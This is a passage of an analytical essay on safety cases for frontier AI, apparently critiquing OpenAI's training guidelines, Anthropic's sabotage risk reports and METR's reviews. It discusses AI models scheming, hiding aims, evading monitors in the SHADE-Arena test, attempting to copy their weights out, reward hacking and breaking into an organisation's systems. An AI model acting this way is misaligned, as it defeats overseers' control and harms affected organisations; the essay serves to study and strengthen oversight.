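| Control | Safeguards cover every route to the model and catch dangerous attempts, and people act on alarms | Coverage, response times and the catch rate for planted attempts | The catch rate for attacks nobody has thought of planting |
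| Trustworthiness | The model behaves in use as it did in tests | Confirmed incidents | How much misbehaviour looks like ordinary work |

In August 2024, inability arguments were enough for some severe risks. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, judged that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for an irreversible loss of human control. Buhl and colleagues expected such arguments to become less useful as models improved, and by 2026 Anthropic's saturated tests had confirmed this for at least one developer and one kind of ability. Losing these arguments is a problem because their conditions are the easiest to recheck. As models become more dangerous, developers have to rely on claims that they can't measure as well.

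For a control argument, the response to an alarm can matter more than the quality of the monitor. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to copy itself out of the company's network, and a monitor independently catches each attempt 99% of the time. If nobody acts on the alarms, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63\%$$

If staff shut the model down at the first alarm, it can succeed only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a 1% chance of happening. A developer that reports the monitor's 99% catch rate but doesn't state the shutdown as a condition leaves out the step that provides most of the protection.

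Some monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways to use this reasoning in a safety case. The developer can monitor it during deployment to support a control argument, or search it for misaligned tendencies before release to support a trustworthiness argument. People can read much of it before release, but wide deployment produces so much text that AI systems have to do most of the reading.

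Both uses require the written reasoning to reveal what the model is really doing. The developer can plant suspicious reasoning and count how often the monitor catches it, but has no similar way to count plans the model never writes down.

Rare faults are a problem for trustworthiness arguments. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points out that a fault can be too rare to show up in evaluations yet still occur in deployment. If a developer tests 100,000 conversations and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be 3 in 100,000. At 10 million conversations a day, 300 would be faulty.

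A model could also hide its aims from the people overseeing it, which researchers call *scheming*. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sketches a safety case against this risk, but says the sketch lacks crucial details that a strong case would need. One confirmed instance of scheming during deployment would refute the claim that the model won't try to scheme. A year without one would be much weaker evidence for that claim, because successful scheming goes unnoticed.

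### Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues recommend keeping a safety case up to date. If a developer estimates that its model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should track the actual share after release. It should also decide in advance when to update the case, such as after a new jailbreak appears or at fixed intervals.

In 2024 Cârlan and co-authors proposed a way to organise this work for frontier AI, building on the dynamic safety cases and safety performance indicators that engineers had developed for other systems, such as self-driving cars. The procedure might run as follows for the imaginary model in the sketch.

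The developer first links a claim, such as "The model is below the red line for cyberattacks", to an indicator, such as a test score with a limit of 45%. Software then compares each new score with the limit. If a score crosses it, the software flags the claim and every claim that depends on it. People then work out what has changed and revise the case. They may find better evidence, add a safeguard, restrict the model or conclude that they can no longer defend the release.

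To flag the right claims, the software needs a record of how they depend on each other. An inability argument usually needs every red line to hold, so a single failure undermines the conclusion. Safeguards can back each other up. If two independent safeguards each stop 99% of attacks, 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both. If one fails, 1 in 100 gets through, so the risk is a hundred times higher even though the other safeguard works as well as before. A flag on the failed safeguard alone wouldn't show that increase.

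The developer also has to keep false alarms under control. If 30 independent indicators each have a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, at least one will go off falsely in about 26% of months. The revision procedure therefore needs a quick way to dismiss false alarms and a rule about who may dismiss them.

Ratiu and colleagues also require, as their top-level claim, that the company has built the indicators into its *safety management system*, the organisation and routines it uses to manage safety, and uses them throughout the product's life. Software can flag a false claim, but this achieves little if the team responsible for the safety case broke up after the launch.

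Indicators with thresholds are also a blunt way to revise an argument. Herd and Heinemann note that these indicators can't express the more complex effects that bad operating results may have on a claim. The indicators also don't directly give credit for a long run of good performance, so experts have to recognise it in periodic reviews. Some claims may have no useful indicator, such as the claim that the developer put a red line in the right place. If that claim were false, every score could stay within its limit while the model was dangerous.

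Cârlan and co-authors demonstrated their approach on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. This reasonably tests whether the parts fit together, but not whether a company would revise a case when doing so meant withdrawing a profitable model. It is unclear whether any developer has adopted the full procedure, although OpenAI has since proposed some similar measures for training.

### The objection from safety engineers

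*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of the method behind it. Researchers often justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but that justification fails if they don't also adopt the techniques those industries use.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that safety cases for frontier AI start too late. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. Much of the work on frontier AI instead concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model, and bases the claim that the model is safe on tests that found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not simply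 because they don't crash in tests. For AI, they want the case to cover choices such as removing information about dangerous weapons from the training data.

They also criticise the structure of some of the arguments. In one published template, evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. The missing argument should state several conditions. To get from "the model failed these hacking tasks" to "the model poses no such risk", the developer has to assume that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the testers brought out the model's full ability, and that nobody has since found better prompts. If the developer doesn't write these assumptions down, nobody is likely to check them.

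Feakins and colleagues pay more attention than most writers on AI safety cases to who accepts the residual risk. They say developers should document everything they have done about it, and a *risk owner* then decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In their example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The remaining scheming may be part of the risk that the developer accepts, and if so, somebody should sign for it.

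The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues than to some other work, because they advise developers to sketch the argument during design, use it to choose safeguards, and keep records for the final case. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss these steps, though only briefly.

A defender of the newer approach could also reply that aircraft are a poor comparison. Engineers choose an aircraft's parts and know what each one does, whereas a neural network's abilities emerge from training, and even its developers don't understand how it works inside. A record of careful training decisions may therefore be weaker evidence about the finished model, and the safety case has to rely more on tests. That is a fair defence of testing, but if developers can't predict a model's behaviour from how they made it, they have all the more reason to keep checking it after release,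 as Feakins and colleagues want.

Others doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* includes the objection that asking people to build an argument for safety encourages motivated reasoning. Clymer replies, in effect, that most of the value comes from making researchers think more clearly. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. They add that safety engineers already know the danger of a document that merely confirms what everyone wants to hear, but the Nimrod's safety case shows that knowing about this danger isn't enough to avoid it.

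One remedy, suggested by Clymer and colleagues, is to review a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical because the risk case originated as a replacement for the safety case, and authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected it. But the ministry's decision was about replacing safety cases, so it doesn't show whether having both would help reviewers.

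### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI included something similar in the guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning that it published on 28 September 2026. That summer, it had paused such training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because the complexity of new levels of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

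According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's summary of OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the training team has to document how it reduces the risk that the model learns to misbehave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the training run. The team should also look for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and for signs that the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.

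Someone else then writes a dissent report, in which they look for flaws in the argument and independently assess the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this should count in their performance reviews.

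The vetoes are worth having. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 88% of the time. But reviewers who rely on the same two documents will often miss the same flaws, which lowers that chance.

Under the guidelines, OpenAI is supposed to activate a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a newly discovered security flaw, might invalidate an approved safety case. This is a good trigger because it doesn't require proof that the case has failed.

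Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, in case nobody is there to see it. But if an engineer acknowledges the alert in time, this rule alone would let training continue even if the problem remained. OpenAI's separate 30-minute rule for security breaches is stricter, because acknowledging the alert isn't enough to satisfy it.

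Neither 卜 nor IT之家 mentions an expiry date for approval, or a limit on how much a model may change before the leaders must approve it again. Such a limit matters more for training than for deployment, because reinforcement learning is meant to change the model. At the start of a run, the leaders approve training a model that doesn't exist yet, based on tests of a weaker one. OpenAI requires documentation before a run starts or continues, which could lead to regular reviews if the company defined when a run counts as "continuing". Approval could expire after each fifth of the planned computation, or sooner if the model passed a specified test score.

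IT之家 also reports that OpenAI recommends being able to trace everything a misaligned model has contributed to after a failure, such as data it generated or work it graded. This resembles the hospital's search through 64,400 drafts, but it may have to go further. If the faulty model graded another model's answers during training, the second model's safety case may also rest on a false claim.

OpenAI's guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the safety documentation and let auditors check whether its claims are true. After serious incidents, the company is to notify affected third parties as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them.

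### Acceptance records and safety cases compared

An acceptance record documents a decision, while a safety case gives the reasons for it. In practice, acceptance records tend to be weak on reasons, and safety cases tend to be weak on documenting the decision.

| | Acceptance record | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Names the person who accepts the risk | May name only the authors and reviewers |
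| Reasoning | An estimate and a few lines of evidence | A chain of claims from the evidence to the conclusion |
| Conditions | Each has a limit, a source of data and an owner | Many appear as assumptions, and some remain unstated |
| Response to failure | An action with a deadline, plus a default | Usually a revised argument |
| End | A fixed date | A time limit if the author includes one |

A safety case could have exposed the flaw in the check that the hospital relied on during its seven weeks on the wrong model. The record required the version identifier to match, and it always did. To justify that check in a safety case, the head of IT would have had to argue that the vendor could not change the model without changing the identifier. A reviewer might well have asked for evidence, and there was none. The record detailed what to do if the identifier changed, but had no place to address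 whether a matching identifier meant that the model was the same.

A developer with a good safety case may know exactly which claim has failed and still have no one with a duty to restrict the model promptly. Some developers partly address this by linking the safety case to a deployment decision. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison from 2025, describes one plan that allows general deployment only after a governance body has approved a safety case. This establishes who gives approval, but the developer still has to decide who can withdraw it and when it expires.

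The safety case and the acceptance record work best together. The developer would write the safety case first and mark the claims its conclusion depends on. Each measurable claim would become a condition in a short acceptance record, with a limit, an owner and an action. The record would also list the claims that nobody can measure, such as that the red lines are in the right places, with the name of the person who judged each one true and a date for judging it again. If these claims far outnumber the measurable ones, the official should know before signing that the decision rests mainly on judgement.

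## Anthropic's risk reports from 2025 to 2026, condition by condition

In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of thirteen claims that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 depended on. It also gave examples of what would undermine them, which provide something like a condition for each claim. Anthropic kept the list, with changes, in two reports in February 2026, then replaced it with a single paragraph in April. These documents are public, so an outsider can follow a condition from one to the next and often find out what Anthropic did when the condition failed or went out of date.

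### Thirteen claims about Claude Opus 4

The October report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for a requirement that did not yet apply. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), required a full argument about misaligned models only after a model passed a certain capability threshold, which Opus 4 had not. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called the report a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing how large the risk was, not arguing that it fell below a limit set beforehand. No release depended on the report, so a failed condition would not have stopped one.

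The report covers *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions, such as corrupting the results of safety research, that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) rated the risk as very low but not negligible, based on the model's limited abilities (Opus 4 often failed at tasks that took more than tens of minutes), the apparent absence of consistent dangerous goals, and the company's own monitoring and security. It gave no probability because it didn't think anyone understood the routes to sabotage well enough to agree on one.

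Five of the thirteen conditions give a fair idea of the list.

*Every widely deployed model has had an alignment audit.* An alignment audit is a set of tests and investigations to check for dangerous goals. A newly fine-tuned model needs one if it is used broadly, even if only by Anthropic's own staff. "Patches" are exempt if they use less than 5% of the audited model's fine-tuning computation and Anthropic doesn't expect them to change the model's behaviour.

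*Many people can see what the model is doing.* The trigger is a deployment where sabotage is possible and fewer than 25 technical staff have "any meaningful visibility" into the model's behaviour. If each of 25 people had an independent 10% chance of noticing a serious problem, the chance that at least one would notice is

$$1 - 0.9^{25} = 93\%$$

If each had a 1% chance, it would be only 22%. How closely people look therefore matters as much as how many there are. Anthropic didn't define "meaningful". At the time, most of its staff who used Claude Code, its programming tool, let it change code without approving each change.

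*The tests can detect an ability to deceive.* The trigger is a new method that lets a model fail a sabotage test less than half as often as Opus 4. One such test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. The model succeeds if it completes the harmful task without making a monitoring model suspicious. In the most favourable set-up, Opus 4 succeeded 26% of the time and failed 74% of the time. Half of that failure rate is 37%, so a model's success rate could more than double, to 63%, before anyone had to reconsider the tests.

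*No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale.* Another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give Claude more opportunities for sabotage. The trigger is credible information that another major developer is using Claude at scale, if Anthropic can't or doesn't stop it by enforcing its terms of use.

*Progress is gradual.* The trigger is a model trained on at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes (single practice attempts) as the previous model the report covers, or with pre-training gains equivalent to five times the computation. Because the baseline changes with each model, three successive models could each be trained on four times as many episodes as the last without meeting the trigger, even though the third would be trained on 64 times as many as the original. The hospital avoids this by comparing every new model with the first one it tested.

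### One newer model covered, two not

Anthropic had collected most of the report's evidence by 20 August 2025 and published the report on 28 October. By then it had also released Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. An appendix reviews all thirteen claims for Opus 4.1. Anthropic had run a lighter audit on that model, found its SHADE-Arena results no more concerning than Opus 4's, and judged it moderately more capable. It concluded that the report covered Opus 4.1.

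For six of the thirteen claims, the only entry is that the release of Opus 4.1 changes nothing. That may be a reasonable answer for a claim about the company's own security. It is a weaker answer for the claim that no major government relies heavily on Claude, because a government could have started to over the summer whether or not Anthropic released a new model. The entry therefore doesn't show whether that claim was still true.

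When it was published, the report did not cover two of Anthropic's newest models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were better at recognising when someone was testing them, which makes good behaviour in an audit weaker evidence. Anthropic openly acknowledged the omission and thought the report would need at least minor revisions to cover them. It had also documented the models' awareness of tests in their system cards. But the report was only practice, so the company had no obligation to revise it, and its next sabotage report came more than three months later.

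### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 again lists thirteen claims, with one added and one removed. By then the company had promised a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to decide each time whether a model had crossed the RSP's threshold for AI research. It called that judgement difficult and subjective.

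The new claim is that the model has no new capabilities that would call Anthropic's monitoring and security into question. The trigger is a dramatic increase in the model's ability to do harm subtly. Anthropic didn't think any single test could establish this, but said that a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena "would clearly be reason for concern". This is the most precise trigger in any of the reports, though models would reach it late. The 60% threshold is close to the 63% that the pilot's rule about failure rates already implied for Opus 4's most favourable set-up.

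Anthropic removed the claim about other developers. By February it expected some frontier developers to use Opus 4.6, so the claim was probably no longer true. It also lowered its ratings of several protections. In the pilot, it had rated other developers' limited use of Claude as a moderate protection against sabotage at those developers, and it now rated this as weak. For sabotage inside governments, it lowered restrictions on what the model could do from strong to moderate, and monitoring from moderate to weak.

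The overall rating stayed at "very low but not negligible", so either it didn't depend on the removed claim or something else improved enough to make up for the loss. Anthropic did have some other evidence, from a few very light tests that gave it no reason to expect Claude to behave differently when working for another developer. But a reader has to compare the two tables to notice that the claim was removed.

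Anthropic also made several smaller changes to the list in February. Audit findings now had to be "major" to cast doubt on the report, whereas the pilot had counted any "new concerning findings". A test in which a model inserted a backdoor (hidden access to a system) now counted only if the backdoor could persist undetected in production code, although Anthropic widened the same trigger to include newly discovered weaknesses in its security. The February table also omits two notes that had set the firmest consequences in the pilot's list. They said that a much larger leap in reasoning, or in most cases a new reasoning mechanism, would warrant "a full revision and re-approval".

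Anthropic's company-wide report of the same month kept all thirteen claims from the Opus 4.6 report, with the 60% score and without the claim about other developers. In it, Anthropic also assessed automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk, and announced a new report every three to six months. The table covers only sabotage, so none of its triggers would have caught the missing bioweapon filters on the contractor platforms.

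The company-wide report also includes an example of Anthropic checking one of its conditions. It gives audit results for two model variants that the company had not reported on before. One refuses less often and is used mainly for safety testing, and the other is for classified government work. In brief audits, Anthropic found some mild problems but no clear sign that either model was trying to undermine its tests. The government variant was already in use, so outsiders learned the results only after it was deployed.

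### Judging the triggers

No trigger in the list has a named owner or a stated interval for checking it, and a checkable condition needs both. Anthropic does say that meeting any trigger would call the report's applicability into doubt until someone investigates further. The table uses the February wording, plus the one claim that appears only in the pilot. Where no interval is stated, the table gives the occasion when someone would most naturally check.

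| Trigger | Measurable? | Likely occasion | Further consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model is in broad use without an audit | Yes, once "broad" has a definition | Each release | Part of the audit again |
| An audit produces major concerning findings | Partly, because "major" is a judgement | Each audit | None stated |
| A study or incident suggests that audits miss dangerous goals | Partly | When it comes to light | None stated |
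| A new method halves the failure rate on a sabotage test | Yes | When someone repeats the tests | None stated |
| Reasoning improves by three months of early-2025 progress, or works by a new mechanism | Partly, because scores don't convert neatly into months | Each release | Full revision for the largest changes, in the pilot only |
| A model's risky abilities peak early in training, then decline | Partly | During training | An investigation, then perhaps a revision |
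| Fewer than 25 staff have visibility | Yes, once "meaningful" has a definition | None | None stated |
| A model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena | Yes | Each release | None stated |
| A model does critical safety work that no expert routinely reviews | Partly | None | None stated |
| A model can insert a lasting backdoor | Only if someone tests for it | A security exercise | None stated |
| A model can copy its weights out of the company | Only if someone tests for it | A security exercise | None stated |
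| A government lets a language model heavily influence high-stakes decisions | Hardly, from outside | A news report | None stated |
| Another major developer uses Claude at scale (pilot only) | Partly, because Anthropic has limited knowledge of how customers use it | None | Enforcement of the terms of use |
| Training grows fivefold | Yes, but only by Anthropic | Each release | None stated |

The triggers that someone would check at a release are generally more reliable than the rest, because a release gives people a date and a reason to look. People get no such prompt when a team shrinks from 30 to 20, or when an expert who used to review a model's work moves to another project. The loss of a reviewer is becoming more important because, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that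 Anthropic merges into its production systems.

Naming owners and dates would take little effort. For the 25-person rule, on the first of each month the head of monitoring could count the people who had read at least 20 of the model's transcripts from each sensitive deployment. If there were fewer than 25, or no count by the fifth, the model in that deployment would need a person's approval for every action until a count showed at least 25. The threshold of 20 transcripts is arbitrary, but it is easier to debate than "meaningful".

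Some triggers also depend on Anthropic noticing something it may have no system for finding. One is the observation that a previously audited model has attempted an "egregiously misaligned action". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's systems in January 2026, and that nobody noticed until August. Both February reports therefore assessed Opus 4.6 without this evidence. Even if someone had noticed at the time, the trigger might not have applied, because it covers only models that have already been audited, and this was an early version.

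### Mythos Preview and the missing table

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, assesses Claude Mythos Preview. It replaces the earlier reports' table with a one-paragraph section called "Observations that could change our risk assessment", which lists no specific observations. Anthropic repeats that its findings may not extend to later models, and says it is "likely to redo our analysis" for new training runs that could plausibly change the assessment.

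The February triggers can still be applied to Mythos Preview, using what Anthropic published about it.

| February trigger | Published evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| New model in broad use | Anthropic used it widely inside the company | Yes, and an assessment followed |
| Three months' progress in reasoning | A larger jump in capability than between earlier releases | Almost certainly |
| SHADE-Arena score above 60% | About 3.8% with long reasoning, and low overall | No |
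| Failure rate halved | Down from about 100% to about 96% with long reasoning | No |
| Fivefold growth in training | Anthropic redacted part of its comparison with earlier models | Outsiders can't tell |
| Major concerning findings | Rare attempts by earlier versions to hide what they were doing | Arguable |
| Further weaknesses in security | Errors in security and monitoring processes, which Anthropic didn't consider a significant risk at this capability level | Arguable |

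We can only infer whether Mythos Preview passed the reasoning trigger. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 came out about three months apart in early 2025. Anthropic's comparison implies that the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gap between those two models, which would put Mythos Preview past the trigger. But Anthropic compared general capabilities, and the trigger is specifically about reasoning.

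So Mythos Preview met at least one trigger and almost certainly two. A new analysis of nearly 60 pages followed, and in that sense the system worked. But the table may have had little to do with it, because Anthropic presents the report as part of carrying out version 3 of the RSP. Unlike with Opus 4.1, Anthropic also didn't go through the old claims one by one, so readers have to do that themselves.

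In the pilot, Anthropic had relied on Opus 4's unreliability at long tasks. By February, Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not reliably, and by April Mythos Preview could do some that take days. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview might be able to carry out every kind of sabotage covered in the new analysis, given enough computation, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. It therefore stopped relying on general limits to the model's abilities, and its safety argument now depended much more on whether the model could act secretly.

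The SHADE-Arena trigger was set too high to help with that question. The success rate with long reasoning rose from about zero to 3.8%, which Anthropic called modest but notable because no earlier model had succeeded at all. A 60% trigger doesn't distinguish 3.8% from 0%. A lower trigger of, say, 5% or 10% that required only a closer look would have made better use of the test.

Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also changed what it was rating. The February report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the April report excluded "honest mistakes". "Catastrophic outcomes" became "significantly harmful outcomes", which sounds broader. Each change is defensible, but together they make the ratings hard to compare.

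### Eight claims in August 2026

In August, Anthropic presented its case about misaligned models as eight claims. The main models were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, which it has no plans to ship, as Constantin reports. The argument distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which affects most of what a model does, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in particular situations. The claims are:

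1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment.
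7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could occur.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

This is a better argument than the pilot's in at least one respect, because a reader can work out how the parts fit together. For unknown pervasive misalignment, the remaining risk depends on claims 3 and 6. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards wouldn't prevent a catastrophe from it is then

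$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.8\%$$

If the phrases mean 5% and 50%, it is 2.5%, about three times as much. Both readings are reasonable, and neither set of numbers is Anthropic's. The risk could therefore change threefold while the wording stayed the same.

Anthropic lists four limitations. Models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Context-dependent misalignment might also be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

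In the pilot, the possibility of sudden change was a condition, with a fivefold rise in training as its trigger. A limitation is a useful warning to readers, but it doesn't oblige anyone to watch for the problem. The claim about other developers also has a successor, a subclaim within the eight claims that catastrophic harm from use outside Anthropic is unlikely compared with harm from use inside it, and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it. The new claim covers more situations but is harder to prove false, since a single credible report about another developer could have refuted the pilot's version.

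Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents, although Benzinga reports that it thought its existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low". Changing a rating because of doubts about one's own argument is good practice, and none of the February triggers would have required this change.

### Thresholds that changed between reports

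The August report opens by listing changes Anthropic had made to the RSP since the previous report. Anthropic had updated the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new chemical and biological weapons. It had also changed the dates that a report covers, the rules on redactions, and how people inside and outside the company review reports.

Updating a threshold can be sensible, particularly if the old one turned out to be impossible to measure. But if one model is below the old threshold in February and another is below the new one in August, a reader can't conclude that both passed the same test. Anthropic could solve this by judging each model against both thresholds for at least one report. If the old threshold no longer makes sense, the company could explain why. Without that comparison, critics will suspect that Anthropic moved the limit because a model was about to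 cross it, and the company will find this hard to disprove even if it isn't true.

### METR's access and findings

METR has reviewed these reports since the pilot. Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR agreed with the rating but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would have helped in places.

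METR was more critical of the February section on automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In both 2026 reviews, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so outside review seems to have changed the documents.

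The two reviews of the August report had very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and call their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording and details of method during Anthropic's check, but no conclusions.

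The veto is still a problem, even though Anthropic didn't use it. If a developer can block publication, the public may see only the reviews the developer can tolerate, so a favourable review is weaker evidence than it looks. Jurkovic and colleagues expected the terms to be different in future.

METR had much better access for the second review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

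The disagreement appears to be about whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

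An estimate of 1.97 is too close to 2 to establish that the true speed-up is below 2. If the standard error were 0.2, an invented but plausible figure, the chance that the true speed-up was above 2 would be about 44%. Anthropic believed its estimate was on the high side, which would lower that chance somewhat. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that seems right.

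As with the hospital's sample of drafts, the verdict depends on who has to prove what. If the developer has to show that its models are below the threshold, 1.97 fails. That rule suits an early-warning threshold, which is supposed to give people time to prepare. A false alarm would lead to some premature preparation, but a missed one could use up that time.

METR's November review came out 113 days after the date its verdict applies to. That delay may be reasonable for such a detailed assessment, but a developer that needs warning can't wait that long. It would be much quicker to have someone outside the research teams make a monthly estimate and send METR a short note whenever the estimate passed 1.8.

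The public also has to take a good deal on trust. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to that review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. This is a real concern, since helping competitors automate their research could increase the risk under review. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so outsiders know roughly what is missing. But METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders can't judge for themselves.

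### Fixed triggers or a fresh analysis

Anthropic had good reasons to move from a list of triggers to a new analysis for each important model. It had noted in the pilot that small amounts of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, so nearly every new model would meet the first trigger. If almost every release requires at least a partial new audit, the other release triggers mostly determine how thorough that audit should be.

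A fixed list of triggers also can't cover every problem. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic accidentally gave its reward code access to the model's written reasoning in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. This could have taught the model to make its reasoning look better, which would weaken any monitoring that relies on it. No trigger in the February table mentions such an error, but the April analysis discusses it at length.

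A trigger that depends on a worse audit result would also miss a model that becomes better behaved and more dangerous at once. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, yet rated its risk higher than before because it was so much more capable.

Defenders of fixed triggers can answer that a new analysis happens only when somebody decides to do one. Anthropic's April wording leaves Anthropic to judge whether a training run "could plausibly change" the assessment. People who want to release a model may find it easy to decide that the run couldn't. A limit written before anyone knows the test results is harder to dispute.

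The April paragraph also applies only to new training runs. A government could start relying on Claude for major decisions, a security team could lose half its staff, or someone could discover an old incident, all without any new training. The company-wide reports would eventually cover these changes, but the reports can be six months apart, in which case a change would go unreported for three months on average. The pilot's list included all of these possibilities, even if nobody had the job of checking them.

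Fixed triggers also help outsiders notice when a claim has been dropped. Readers can see that Anthropic removed the claim about other developers because it had listed the claim in a table and later published the table without it. If each report makes its case afresh, a weak argument that used to be essential can disappear, and few readers will notice.

Relying on fresh analysis alone seems easier to justify for the models themselves than for changes that happen between releases. Anthropic could therefore write a new analysis for every model that is clearly more capable than the last, and keep a short list of triggers for everything that can change in between: staffing, the review of safety-critical work, use by governments and other developers, security weaknesses and newly discovered incidents. Each trigger would need an owner, a date and an action.

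The list should also have a changelog. Anthropic added one to the Mythos Preview report three days after publication, when it corrected, among other things, a passage that had overstated how much of a monitoring system its testers had attacked. With a changelog for its conditions, the company could still delete a condition that had become false or useless, but it would have to record who removed it, why, and what the assessment relied on instead.

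## What regulators and other developers require after a model is approved

Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a changelog of what they change, and why, in the report that justifies offering a model in Europe. Other laws and company policies also cover the period after approval, with very different levels of detail. The same questions apply to all of them. Must the developer state the conditions that its approval depends on? Must anyone check those conditions at set intervals? Who has to be told about a lapse, and what happens next?

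### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, because these models could create what the Act calls *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers can meet those duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from these developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

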